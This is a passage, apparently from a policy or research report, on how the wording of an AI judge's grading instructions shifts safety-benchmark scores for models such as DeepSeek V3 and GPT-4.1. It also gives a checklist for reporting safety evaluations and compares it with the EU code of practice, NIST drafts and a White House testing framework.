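Running more conversations reduces sampling error but not the variation caused by the grader's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers with 12 different sets of instructions, all using the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instructions. Some of the instructions differed in structure, for instance by asking the grader to check each claim separately. But rewording alone, with structure and framing held fixed, moved the rate by as much as 20.1 percentage points.

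Rewording the grader's instructions affected some models much more than others. GPT-4.1's harmful rate moved by only 2.1 points, perhaps because few of its answers were borderline. Using one grader for both models therefore doesn't solve the problem, since rewording its instructions can shift one score more than the other. Across the 12 sets of instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful rate ranged from 7.2 points below GLM-5's to 1.8 points above it, so the wording moved the gap by 9 points. By comparison, with 1,900 conversations per cell, the sampling error on a gap like the one between 86% and 89% is about 2 points either way.

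When two models score close together, the difference between them has to be larger than that noise to be meaningful. Large differences remain visible despite it. For example, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate under all 12 sets of instructions. The study had no human labels, so we can't tell from it which instructions were most accurate, and its grader was also one of the six models tested.

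Replacing the scoring method can distort the results more. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, using a program that looked for refusal phrases instead of an AI judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

A tester can grade the same transcripts with several sets of instructions, which costs less than running new conversations. The tester can then publish the range of gaps between the models' scores and ask people to label the answers that receive different grades. If the models' ranking changes within that range, the tester shouldn't claim that one is safer.

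### What to report

The table lists what readers need to know about a safety score. The last column gives the nearest requirement in the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Companies that sign the code give this information to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report.

| Item | What the tester should publish | Nearest requirement in the EU code |
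|---|---|---|
| Snapshot and date | Exact model version and dates of testing | Versions on the market and how their safeguards differ |
| Access route | API, app, agent product or cloud host, and type of account | How the company ran the evaluation |
| Prompt text | Full system prompt, including anything the test software adds | The company's own system prompt |
| Effort | Reasoning setting and average reasoning tokens | How the company drew out the model's abilities, which can include computing time |
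| Safeguards | Which were on, off or unknown | All safety mitigations, and a comparison of risk with them in place and with the model fully elicited |
| Blocks and fallbacks | How many of each, and how they counted | How the company scored the evaluation |
| Attempts | Number per scenario, and whether the attacker could adapt | No specific rule |
| Grader | Model, full instructions and agreement with people | How the company scored the evaluation |
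| Uncertainty | Sample size, margin of error and repeated scenarios | Sample size and statistical power, as examples of rigour |

The code goes further than the checklist in some ways. Companies must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Their testing must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use, which covers two of the four questions. Evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Bowen and colleagues worried that later drafts might drop the second draft's comparison of risk with and without mitigations, but the final text keeps a version of it.

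The AI Office gets the full Model Report, but companies have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The chapter concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. So a chart comparing two chatbots on self-harm could fall outside it. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

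The code is also voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with the binding law, the EU's AI Act, in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Article 92 lets officials test a model themselves through its API or by other technical means. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required reasonable care against critical harms, but it did not explicitly require results from before and after mitigations.

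Under the code, a company must update its Model Report after launch when something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. Loosening a classifier might be serious enough to trigger an update, but outside testers wouldn't necessarily hear about it.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmarks can confuse different kinds of performance or misstate the uncertainty. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST sought comments until 31 March 2026 on draft voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

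The international guidance does not cover the problems that matter most here. A network of government institutes from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, completed its first best-practice document in July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, NAAIMES (2026), excludes the interpretation of results and safeguard testing, including automated tests of refusal. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents.

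On 3 August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House hadn't released the document or the testing metrics, so outsiders couldn't tell which configuration companies would have to test.
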